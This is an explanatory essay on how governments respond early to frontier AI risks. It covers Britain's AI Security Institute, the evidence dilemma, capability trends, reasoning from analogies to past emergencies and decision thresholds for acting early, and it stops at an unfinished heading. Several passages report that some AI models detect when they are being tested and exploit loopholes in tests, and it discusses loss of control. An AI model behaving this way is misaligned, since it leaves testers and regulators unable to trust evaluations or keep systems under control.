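# Early government responses to frontier AI risks and the analogies drawn from other emergencies

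## The problem of acting before the danger is established

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a danger while specialists still disagree about how large it is, or whether it will come at all. Advanced artificial intelligence has put them in that position since about 2023. On 30 November 2026, for example, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament's Liaison Committee that AI might outpace human control. He was reading from the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the government's AI testing body. The passage he read, which appears in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, began "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" and was much more guarded than the headlines.

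Burnham acted on his advisers' judgement even though they held it tentatively. He set up a cabinet committee on AI and promised to put the subject at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. He also asked AI companies to be transparent, but the announcement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, contains no order to any developer to stop or slow down. Nobody could tell at the time whether this was too much to do on such a tentative judgement or too little for a danger of the size the advisers described.

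### The basic terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming or operating a computer, while older systems did only one. Because the most capable models keep changing, a rule about frontier AI covers different models each year unless its drafters set a fixed threshold.

An *early response* is anything a government does about a danger before anyone has established its size. It may be as mild as paying for tests or as severe as a ban. *Reaction time* is the time from a warning until a government measure takes effect, so a speech or a promise of legislation does not end it.

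The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose directors wrote to Burnham, is an early response to frontier AI risks. It grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, told the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI's abilities were accelerating. Sunak announced the institute that November at an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Responding to a warning with a new institution in the same calendar year is quick for a government, but the institution it created was a source of knowledge. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the science department and the first state-backed organisation of its kind. Its staff test frontier models, study safeguards and advise ministers. Their tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology,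 and, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, whether a model can do simplified pieces of AI research or copy itself across computers. In a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister gives the purpose as building an evidence base so that the government can understand the risks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed the name in February 2025, explaining in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its scientists were not there to rule on free speech or bias. AISI is well funded by the standards of the field. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

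People use *loss of control* for events of very different size. Here it means an AI system acting outside its operators' instructions in a way they cannot stop in time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the most widely cited scientific review of the subject, uses the term more narrowly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. If a program breaks into another company's computers over a weekend and its operators shut it down on Monday, that is a loss of control in the wider sense but not the narrower one. The report's finding that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control concerns the narrower sense, and it rests on evidence published before December 2025.

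Officials have been vaguer. A parliamentarian asked how the British science department defines the term. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), the minister responsible for AI, began the reply by saying that models may behave in unintended or unforeseen ways, and that many experts take seriously the possibility that this could lead to loss of control. The House of Lords Library quotes a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about potential future risks from autonomous systems that evade human oversight.

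*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems developing more capable AI systems with little or no human work. People expect it to speed up progress because each new system then develops the next. Downing Street describes it as AI that could build itself "without human control", which is slightly different, because a company could leave all the work to machines and still decide at each step whether to continue. The worry is that this decision would become a formality. According to the account of the AISI letter by Inc. Russia, a business news site, problems could start well before full automation. Once AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies have to use other AI systems to check them, and an error that those systems miss can affect the next generation of models.

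### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues gave the general problem its usual name, the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", which may then become entrenched. Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave their societies exposed to harm. The report is the second in a series that governments requested at the Bletchley summit. Over 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations.

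People often restate the first half as "early measures may prove needless", which adds to the original wording. An early measure can go wrong in at least three ways: it may fail to work, it may do damage of its own, or the danger it was meant for may never arrive. Only the last is a *false alarm*, meaning burdensome action against a danger that does not come. The opposite error, inaction against a danger that does come, is a *missed alarm*. Waiting helps with these to different degrees. Better evidence that AI can help someone build a weapon would make a false alarm less likely, but a legislator would learn very little from it about whether a particular licensing rule would stop that person.

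Evidence of danger is slow to arrive partly because pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues describe as an "evaluation gap". Models also now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Secrecy adds to the delay, because developers have commercial reasons to withhold information. According to Inc. Russia's account of the AISI letter, they also increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release. Some of those models may never go on sale, and outside testers who wait for a public version are examining older technology.

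The dilemma is sharper for some dangers than for others, though. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, researchers have modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical argument. Burnham's speech mixed the two kinds of danger. He said that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That is a count of past events, although victims and investigators who look harder for AI will also find more of it. The claim about outpacing human control is a forecast that a count of attacks cannot confirm.

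Biological weapons fall somewhere in between, and AI companies have already had to decide whether to act without proof of danger. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. If no attack follows, it may be because the safeguards prevented one or because nobody was ever going to try. A successful precaution therefore looks much like a false alarm afterwards, which makes it hard to learn from early responses even once the outcomes are known.

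### How fast capabilities have moved

The clearest British measurements concern hacking. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can finish without human direction was doubling about every eight months, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the science department (DSIT). ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026, with newer models in the sample, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. In ordinary programming, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Inc. Russia, citing the AISI letter, reports that Anthropic's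 Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's AI research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

None of these numbers measures danger directly. Task length is the time a person would need, and the length of task an AI system can handle depends on how often it has to succeed. Bengio and colleagues describe half-hour tasks done reliably, while DSIT's release describes hour-long software tasks done a little over 40% of the time. Test problems are also tidier than real networks. The 26% comes from a developer's account of its own work, and AISI's directors acknowledged, according to Inc. Russia, that much of their data consists of such internal estimates. They did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous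 results. The share of tasks also does not measure the rate of progress, since the remaining 74% may include the work that limits it.

Even so, lawmakers can compare these figures with the time they take to respond. Suppose a law takes effect two years after the first warning. If task length doubles every eight months, the systems available by then can handle tasks eight times as long as those that prompted the warning could. With a doubling time of five months, the factor is about 28. A system that handles tasks 28 times as long is not necessarily 28 times as dangerous, and the trend may not hold for two years. But if lawmakers write rules for current systems, those systems will probably be obsolete by the time the rules take effect. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that what keeps her up at night is the speed of the technology relative to "the institutions like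 governments that have to respond".

Governments also have limited time before new abilities spread to *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download and run. In AISI's cyber tests, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier; through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Developers cannot recall the files once they are published, and users can remove safeguards from them more easily than from closed models. If the gap stays the same, a government has roughly half a year to act on a new hacking ability while only a few companies have it. It can still wait longer, but it will lose some of the options it was keeping open.

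### Three questions, and what could answer them

Governments respond differently when the danger is not yet established, and a single government can change its tone quickly. Kyle told his audience in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists"; twenty-one months later, Burnham was speaking of a tipping point. In the United States, President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

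With so little direct evidence about the future of AI, officials and advocates argue for or against oversight by comparing AI to past emergencies, such as a pandemic, the atomic bomb, a reactor accident or a bank failure. Bengio and colleagues draw a more limited analogy to infectious disease to explain why several imperfect safeguards are better than one. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infection, although none of them works every time.

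Each analogy has to be checked feature by feature, using the same seven features for every past emergency, because a comparison may be sound for one policy and misleading for another. With infectious disease, for example, the arithmetic of layered protection carries over to AI well enough, provided that the layers fail independently of one another. But unlike viruses, some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. This difference weakens the argument that testing will give early warning more than it weakens the argument for layers of protection.

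Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, and each has different uses. Decision theorists can work out when it is worth acting before the danger is established, given assumptions about how bad the harm would be, whether it could be reversed and how much one would learn by waiting. They cannot supply the probabilities, which account for most of the disagreement about AI. Experimenters can test whether an analogy changes people's judgement by giving it to one group and withholding it from another. But an analogy can change people's judgement without being a good one, and volunteers answering a questionnaire are in a different position from a cabinet with lawyers and a budget.

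Past cases offer richer evidence, because a historian can trace who gave a warning, who ignored it and how long the measure took. One well-documented case is enough to prove that something can happen, but not to show how often it does. Any list of famous emergencies is also a biased sample, because disasters and notorious blunders are heavily documented, while warnings that someone handled quietly, or that came to nothing and did no harm, are mostly forgotten. Nor can anyone rerun 1976 or 2020 to see what a different decision would have changed.

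Unlike the analogies with other emergencies, the record of AI policy since 2023 concerns AI itself. Researchers can use it to measure reaction times and to compare what governments promised with what they did. But the record is short, and much of it consists of governments describing their own measures and companies describing their own models. A year without incidents after a new rule proves little. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about testers, whose failure to find a risk does not mean that the risk is low. A careful reader of statutes and draft powers to halt an AI system can establish who may give the order, on what finding and subject to whose review, but not whether a minister would sign it at short notice on advice described as "highly uncertain".

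## How an analogy can support a policy

An argument from analogy uses a *source case*, an event people already know about, to draw a conclusion about a *target case*, the new situation they face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes the argument in three steps: the source case resembles the target case in certain known respects; the source case also has some further feature; so the target case has that feature too, or a similar one. The premises never guarantee the conclusion. At best they make it very likely, and often they only make it worth investigating.

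Politicians have long used arguments of this form to press for early action. After President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower to seek American support for a military response. Eden wrote that Hitler had built up his position through planned moves that most people in Western Europe excused, and that Nasser was now beginning a planned campaign of his own. Eisenhower might prefer to wait until Nasser's intentions were plain, he wrote, but "this was the argument which prevailed in 1936". *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) quotes the letter.

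Germany in the 1930s is the source case and Egypt in 1956 is the target. The supposed likeness is a leader who carries out a plan one move at a time, and the further feature is that waiting made him harder to stop. The argument is weakest in the supposed likeness. Eden was "convinced" that Nasser had such a plan, but Eisenhower would have had to treat Nasser's intentions as known when he might have learned them by waiting. An advocate who compares AI today with the first week of a pandemic takes the same risk, because an outbreak counts as the start of a pandemic only if it later becomes one.

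### What makes a likeness count

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument from analogy, and the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a fuller account in 1966. The *positive analogy* is everything known to be true of both cases, and the *negative analogy* is everything known to be true of only one. The *neutral analogy* is what people know about the source case but not yet about the target. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, because nobody would need to infer what they already knew about the target.

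People who disagree about an AI analogy often disagree about this sorting. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology. Both have peaceful and hostile uses, a similarity that belongs to the positive analogy. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases their files, a difference that belongs to the negative analogy. Makrehchi also counts irreversible, possibly catastrophic failure as a similarity, but nobody has yet seen AI fail on that scale, so it belongs to the neutral analogy. The comparison might support the claim that AI could fail this way, but that claim cannot be one of its premises.

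The number of similarities between two things does not measure the strength of an argument from analogy. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons. But having a moon does little to explain why there is life on Earth. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* makes the general point that two things can share many properties without this supporting the claim that they share some other particular property. An additional premise has to connect the shared properties to the inferred one.

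Hesse looked for that premise inside the source case. She listed the features of the two cases in parallel columns, with similarities running across and connections between features running down, and she required those connections to be causal. The analogy also fails, on her account, if an essential part of the causal mechanism has been shown to be missing from the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the causal requirement too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and inferred that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve features and the thirteenth. He was right, but he was using the analogy to decide what to test, and he ended his list with "Let the experiment be made". A cabinet seldom has an easy test available, so it needs the causal link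 more than Franklin did.

In the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of *structure-mapping*, which she first published in 1983 and summarises in *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), people see an analogy by matching relations between parts, whatever the parts look like. Electric current resembles water in a pipe because voltage drives current through a resistance much as pressure drives water, although a wire looks nothing like a pipe. Two laboratories with identical furniture need not be analogous, but a virus and a computer program could be, because each copy makes further copies.

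Unfortunately, people more readily recall cases that resemble the present one on the surface than cases that share its underlying relations. Gentner describes an experiment in which volunteers had to argue for something by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the new situation resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Experts do better within their own field, but the first emergency an official thinks of may well be the one that looks most like the present, and a more useful precedent may not occur to anyone in the room.

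A close match of relations is not enough for a good argument either. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that Mars could support life. Antarctica is more like the freezing Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but because cold makes life less likely, the microbes are a better argument for life on the warmer Mars. Someone comparing emergencies has to ask whether each shared feature helps the proposed policy, hinders it or makes no difference.

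The philosopher Paul Bartha turned this into a test in 2010. In the source case, the shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred feature, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target. The connection can be a proof, as in mathematics, but in policy arguments it is nearly always causal. In the Suez analogy, the connection is that each unopposed move left Germany stronger for the next one. The analogy therefore depends on whether holding the canal would have made Egypt stronger in the same way, and much less on whether Nasser resembled Hitler in other respects, such as his speeches.

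### Methods made for policymakers

In 1986, the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May published *Thinking in Time*, which offers a simpler routine for officials, who rarely have time for philosophy of science. As *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes it, staff first sort their beliefs about the situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume. When somebody brings up a past case, they list its similarities to the present and its differences. May's rule of thumb was that a group with fewer than three of each should keep talking.

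For Burnham's warning of November 2026, the known column would contain AISI's measurements of hacking ability in tests. The unclear column would contain whether those abilities carry over to defended networks, and the presumed column would contain the assumption that the trend will continue. For presumptions, Neustadt and May also had what they called Alexander's Question: what new evidence would change your mind? The routine makes people slow down and write things out, but it does not show which differences matter. A group can satisfy May's rule with three trivial differences as well as with three that are fatal to the analogy, so it still needs something like Bartha's test once it has the lists.

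Donato's success story is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy's advisers compared a surprise air strike on Cuba with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade him against the strike. They dropped less instructive parallels with Suez and the Berlin blockade. Neustadt and May had not yet written down their method, so the crisis is evidence that leaders can examine analogies carefully under pressure, but not that giving them a form to fill in makes them do so.

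In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) argues that leaders use analogies to help make decisions, not only to justify decisions they have made on other grounds. He draws on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents on the Vietnam War. According to a reader's notes on the book, Khong identifies six tasks for which leaders use a past case. It helps them define the situation, judge what is at stake, find a policy, and assess whether that policy will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

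Khong tries to explain why President Lyndon Johnson fought in Vietnam the way he did in 1965. Johnson's advisers gave him options ranging from withdrawal to massive bombing and a call-up of reserves, and he chose gradually increasing air attacks and 100,000 ground troops. The wish to contain communism and keep American promises credible explains why he fought, but it would explain the heavier attacks that the military chiefs wanted at least as well. The analogy with the Korean War explains his choice better. Officials remembered that war as a reason to resist aggression from the north and also, because China had entered it, as a reason not to provoke China. They also learned from the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler that giving way would have worse consequences later. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954 was a warning against fighting there at all, but it influenced them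 less.

Khong concludes that these three analogies can account for the American choices. His best evidence is that officials used them repeatedly in private, where they had no public to persuade. But domestic politics could also have favoured a middle course, and it is hard to think of a decision that would refute a theory in which analogies serve six different purposes.

### Four uses, with different burdens of proof

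An official may use an analogy to predict what will happen, justify a policy, copy an institution or warn of a danger. Arguments often shift from one use to another without anyone noticing.

An analogy needs the most evidence when it is used to make a prediction. Someone who says that AI will spread, fail or provoke a backlash as an earlier technology did has to show what caused that outcome and that the same cause is at work now. A warning needs much less evidence, because it only has to show that something can happen. That makes the possibility worth taking seriously but doesn't establish how likely it is. A warning can therefore support cheap steps such as monitoring and research, but it gives little support to a ban unless the person giving it can also say something about likelihood.

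When officials copy an institution from another field, the conditions it needs to work matter more than how closely the two dangers resemble each other. The legal scholar Ellen Goodman, writing in the journal *Critical AI*, reviews proposals to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, consumer products, pharmaceuticals or pollution. Drug approval could be a good model for AI even if AI were nothing like a medicine. But a pill stays the same after approval, while a developer can update an AI model every month, so anyone who wants to copy drug approval has to add a rule for updates or explain why one is unnecessary.

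A speaker who uses an analogy to justify a policy has already made up his mind. Mumford argues that since the start of the "war on terror" analogies have been used more for ideological justification and less for rational decision-making. The analogy a leader has in mind privately can differ from the one used in public. Mumford cites Bob Woodward's account of a meeting on the day after the attacks of September 2001, in which President George W. Bush was frustrated that everyone was thinking about the Gulf War. Bush considered that the wrong analogy and had Vietnam in mind. A justification can still be sound, and listeners should test it as they would a prediction. They should also remember that the speaker chose the analogy from many past cases because it suited the policy.

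### Seven features, and a building on fire

Bartha's test has to start from a particular policy, because a difference that undermines one proposal may not matter for another. For early responses, most of the relevant similarities and differences concern seven features.

| Feature | What to ask | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth against reaction time | How much larger does the danger become before a measure takes effect? | Whether to prepare powers and staff in advance |
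| Delay between cause and visible harm | How long can the danger build up unseen? | Whether waiting for visible harm is safe |
| Reversibility | Can people undo the harm, and can they undo the measure? | How much evidence to demand first |
| Number of actors | How many people or organisations hold the source of the danger? | Whether to supervise the holders or set general rules |
| Instruments | Do specialists accept a way to measure it? | Whether a fixed reading can start a measure |
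| Adaptation | Does the danger change in response to countermeasures? | Whether a safeguard that worked once keeps working |
| Cost | What does the countermeasure cost, and who pays? | How many false alarms people will put up with |

Suppose someone proposes an AI incident team with powers like those of a fire brigade, which can enter a building and cut off its electricity without the owner's consent. The source case is a fire in an office building. The target case is an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) that breaks into another company's computers during a programming job and starts copying itself there.

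Towns keep fire brigades because a fire grows faster than anyone could recruit firefighters. If a danger doubles every *d* minutes and help takes *r* minutes, the danger grows by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*) before help arrives. A fire that doubled every minute would be 256 times its original size when a crew arrived after eight. This is only an illustration, since real fires run short of fuel or air, but the same calculation applies to AI on two different timescales. A program that copies itself could spread within hours, and a standing team is a good response to that. The abilities of new models grow over months. If they doubled every five months, a law that took forty months would also arrive after 256-fold growth, and a faster incident team would not shorten that delay.

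A fire brigade can rely on telephone calls because smoke usually appears soon after a fire starts. An intruder can remain in a network unnoticed for much longer, and a fault that enters a model during training may be discovered only after the model's release. A team that waited for a call would miss both, so unlike a fire brigade, it would need access to developers' records.

The comparison is closer on reversibility. Neither firefighters nor an incident team can undo the worst harm, such as deaths in a fire or the publication of stolen data. But both can usually undo the emergency measure, because people can go back into the building and operators can restart the system. This is a good reason to let the incident team act first and explain itself afterwards. However, a fire that is out generally stays out, while switching off an AI agent ends the incident only if someone can find every copy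 of it.

Almost everyone owns something that can start a fire, so governments regulate buildings rather than matches. Only a few companies hold the most capable AI models, at least for the four to seven months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in AISI's hacking tests. This difference favours more control than the fire analogy suggests, because officials can watch those few companies directly while their lead lasts.

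A smoke detector measures something that everyone accepts as a sign of fire, and somebody can usually confirm the fire by looking. Testers have not agreed on a result that marks the start of an AI incident, so the law would have to define a *trigger*, the finding that permits or requires an emergency measure, and say whose judgement establishes it. The team would also have to keep retesting its methods because some AI models, unlike fires, behave differently when tested, and a criminal directing a model will look for gaps.

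A false fire alarm interrupts the people in the building for perhaps half an hour. Disconnecting a widely used AI service could stop work at thousands of firms that had no part in the incident and send the developer's customers to a rival.

Some of these seven answers matter more than others for a given policy, so they can't be added up into a score. People leave a building on an unconfirmed alarm, though many alarms are false, because leaving causes little disruption and someone can soon check for a fire. Any rule to act on the first alarm depends on these two conditions. They hold fairly well for disconnecting one runaway agent and badly for closing a whole commercial service, so the building fire analogy supports the first power much better than the second.

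### Whether to argue from analogies to AI at all

Some critics would give up such comparisons altogether. People have compared AI with the human brain, nuclear fission, climate change, the mastery of fire and even a meeting with extraterrestrials, all examples that *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits to the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. With so many comparisons available, an advocate can find a precedent for almost any policy. Arguments about history were central to both sides of the American debate over Afghanistan in 2009, according to *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* (Brands and Suri, 2016), so history alone evidently did not settle it.

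Policymakers who misread one crisis may also carry the mistake into the next, where it looks like fresh experience. The American think tank FPRI (2016) traces how the First World War influenced American policy in the Balkans, which influenced the response in Libya, which in turn influenced the approach to Syria.

Another danger in an emergency is that people stop looking for information. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making* describes analogies as shortcuts that seem good enough when leaders have to act almost at once. Khong's account of Vietnam, according to the reader's notes, adds that leaders who have settled on an analogy favour the evidence that fits it and discount the rest. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* is more pessimistic, arguing that people who use historical analogies are typically motivated reasoners already and that the flaw is intrinsic to the method.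 If so, better lists of similarities will not help much, because the person compiling them wants a particular answer.

The philosopher John Norton makes a deeper objection. He denies that any universal principle makes things which share some properties share others. A good analogical inference rests on particular facts about the target, which somebody has to establish by investigation. It seems to follow that anyone who has done the investigation can drop the analogy. For example, an engineer who knows how fast a program copies itself does not need to compare it to a spreading fire. This argument is persuasive for predictions but less so for borrowed institutions. People have decades of experience with fire brigades and drug regulators, and they cannot learn from facts about AI models how an agency behaves after ten years without an emergency. People can also use an analogy to decide which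 facts to look for.

Defenders of analogy usually answer the critics on practical grounds. FPRI calls analogy the most common method by which policymakers use historical knowledge, and Donato argues that giving it up without a sufficient replacement would leave them worse off. On this view, officials will compare AI with past emergencies whatever scholars advise, so somebody should check the comparisons. That is a good argument for checking, but it does not show that checked analogies lead to better decisions than no analogies, and neither does one well-managed crisis in 1962. Checking is probably most useful to people other than the person who made the comparison. A minister who chose a comparison to suit a policy may ignore a list of differences, but a parliamentary committee can question him about them in public.

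Another remedy is to use several analogies at once. Goodman concludes that AI law will have to borrow from many precedents without committing to any one. Makrehchi draws safety rules from the nuclear comparison, and training and competition policy from the Industrial Revolution. The last fifty years of computing lead Makrehchi to expect that a few companies will dominate production while use spreads widely. This approach works well as long as each comparison is used only for the policy it supports.

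Makrehchi has weaker support for the conclusion that history offers no example of a true singularity, a break after which familiar institutions stop working. One of the cases listed is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which Makrehchi says evolving states and markets absorbed. European states and markets did absorb it, but many American societies lost most of their people and then their governments. When the survivors' successors draw up a list of recoveries, they tend to leave such cases out.

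Makrehchi, however, says in advance what would count against comparing AI with ordinary technological change, which few people who use analogies do. The signs would include sudden failures of the simple trends that now predict AI performance, harm that grows faster than oversight, and evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training without human supervision.

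## When acting early is better than waiting for evidence

A government that waits for signs like the ones Makrehchi lists, such as harm that grows faster than oversight, will know more when it acts but may have less left to protect. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for pollution and the loss of wilderness, and the core of their answer requires only multiplication.

### A threshold for acting

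Suppose that a danger is real with probability *p*, and that if it is real it will cause a loss *L*. A measure against it costs *C* and averts a share *a* of the loss. A government that has to decide once and for all should act if

*p* × *L* × *a* > *C*

Suppose a harm has a 10% chance of occurring and would cause a loss of £100 billion, and a measure costing £5 billion would avert 80% of that loss. The measure averts an expected loss of £8 billion (0.1 × 100 × 0.8), so acting has an expected net benefit of £3 billion. The government would be right to spend the £5 billion even though there is a 90% chance that the alarm is false.

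The probability is usually the most disputed of these numbers. Dividing the cost by the loss the measure could avert gives the probability at which acting breaks even, here 5/80, or 6.25%. Advisers who disagree about whether a danger has a 10% or a 30% chance of being real may still agree that the chance is above 6.25%. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends a related method, breakeven analysis, for cases where nobody can assign probabilities but everybody accepts some bounds. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth adopting anywhere in that range. But if the costs and benefits of a technology could each be anything from zero to $900 billion, the method gives no answer, and many disputes about advanced AI look more like this.

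Governments can often postpone the decision, though. Suppose that ours can wait until it knows for certain whether the danger is real, and that late action would still avert a share *b* of the loss. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × (100*b* − 5), because the government pays only in the one case in ten where the danger is real. That beats acting now, which is worth 3, only if *b* is more than 35%. In general, waiting is better if

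(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *L* × (*a* − *b*)

The left side is the expected benefit of not responding to a false alarm, and the right side is the expected extra harm from responding late. Two people who both put a danger at 10% can therefore disagree about waiting if only one of them thinks a late response would still work. Much of the argument over AI is about whether a late response would work, even when it sounds like an argument about probabilities.

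Assuming that certainty will arrive favors waiting. Suppose instead that the later evidence is right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. Out of 100 such cases, the government would act late in 26, of which 18 would be false alarms, and it would miss 2 of the 10 real dangers. Waiting is then worth 8*b* − 1.3, so late action has to avert more than about 54% of the loss for waiting to be better than acting early. One reason to expect this weaker evidence is that some AI models behave differently when someone tests them.

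The evidence also has to come in time. If the share of harm that late action can avert halves every six months, it falls from 80% to 35% in about seven months, so a study that takes a year is too slow, however good it is. An exercise on climate policy in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) leads to the same conclusion. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action. Evidence about AI and hacking comes fairly quickly, from tests and real attacks, but evidence about severe loss of control may come only with the event.

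### Irreversibility on both sides

In 1974 the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* how the chance to learn more affects whether an irreversible decision is worth making. Claude Henry published the same idea that year. If a company builds over a wilderness, people who later discover how much they valued it cannot get it back, whereas leaving it untouched lets them decide whether to build once they know more. This gives the untouched land an extra value that an ordinary forecast of costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call it *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

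Advocates of restraint can apply this to AI models, which nobody can recall once their files are published, and their opponents can apply it to regulation, because firms that buy special equipment to comply with a rule cannot recover the money if the rule proves pointless. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) combines both kinds of irreversibility in one example. Society can pay $2 billion to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that accumulates. Each ton now does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability.

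Waiting ten years and acting only if the damage rises to $30 is better than acting at once by $87 million, because half the time society never has to pay. A standard cost-benefit analysis still favours acting at once, since spending $2 billion prevents $2.5 billion of damage. But if the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage lasts longer, and acting at once becomes better than waiting by $162 million.

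Pindyck's next result, that more uncertainty can make waiting more valuable, is harder to accept. If future damage is either $0 or $40 a ton, which leaves the average unchanged, the advantage of waiting (with the original 2% decay) grows to $506 million. Society adopts the policy in the bad case whether or not it waits, so the value of waiting depends only on the good case, where society now has more reason to regret having paid for the policy. Great uncertainty is therefore not, by itself, a valid argument for acting now. However, the example assumes that the policy will work as well on new emissions in ten years as it does today, and that damage rises only in proportion to pollution. People who fear that AI could escape human control reject the first assumption because they think late action might avert nothing.

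Few measures are completely irreversible. If the government can recover half the cost of the 5 billion measure when the danger proves unreal, acting now is worth 5.25 billion, and waiting is better only if late action still averts more than 57.5% of the loss. If it can recover 90%, that threshold rises to 75.5%, close to the 80% that immediate action averts, so there is hardly any reason to delay a measure that costs almost nothing to undo.

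*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models people as learning about a technology both by letting time pass and by developing it further. Development is risky because it cannot be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if the news is bad. But a complete halt would also prevent people from learning what they can learn only by building the next system, which is an argument for slowing down rather than stopping.

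### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people cannot know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it in the early stages, when they still could. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In the threshold, *p* and *L* are unclear at first, and as they become clearer, *C* rises and *b* falls. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds the political reason: people and businesses arrange their affairs around the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it.

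Collingridge thought control was still possible. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has instead become concentrated in a few companies with enormous data centres. This makes supervision easier, but it also makes any one company's mistakes harder to correct, because so many customers depend on that company.

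Experience since 1980 has been more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. Rich countries, for example, cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes such successes partly to familiar mechanisms of harm. A new product may be poorly understood, but its exhaust gases still follow known chemistry. Control was slower and more contentious where scientists first had to discover the mechanism, as when chemists found that gases long thought harmless were destroying the ozone layer. The same article lists AI among the "weakly defined technologies", whose single name covers many activities with different risks. Rules based on such a name tend to miss some dangerous activities and cover some harmless ones.

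This gives some guidance about which AI risks regulators can wait to address. When criminals use AI to break into computers, they exploit kinds of software flaw that security specialists have repaired for decades, so regulators have a reasonable chance of catching up. Loss of control would involve a mechanism that specialists have no such experience fixing. Catching up late is also acceptable only where the damage does not suddenly become permanent. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes this qualification even about the environmental successes it describes.

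### The precautionary principle and what it forbids

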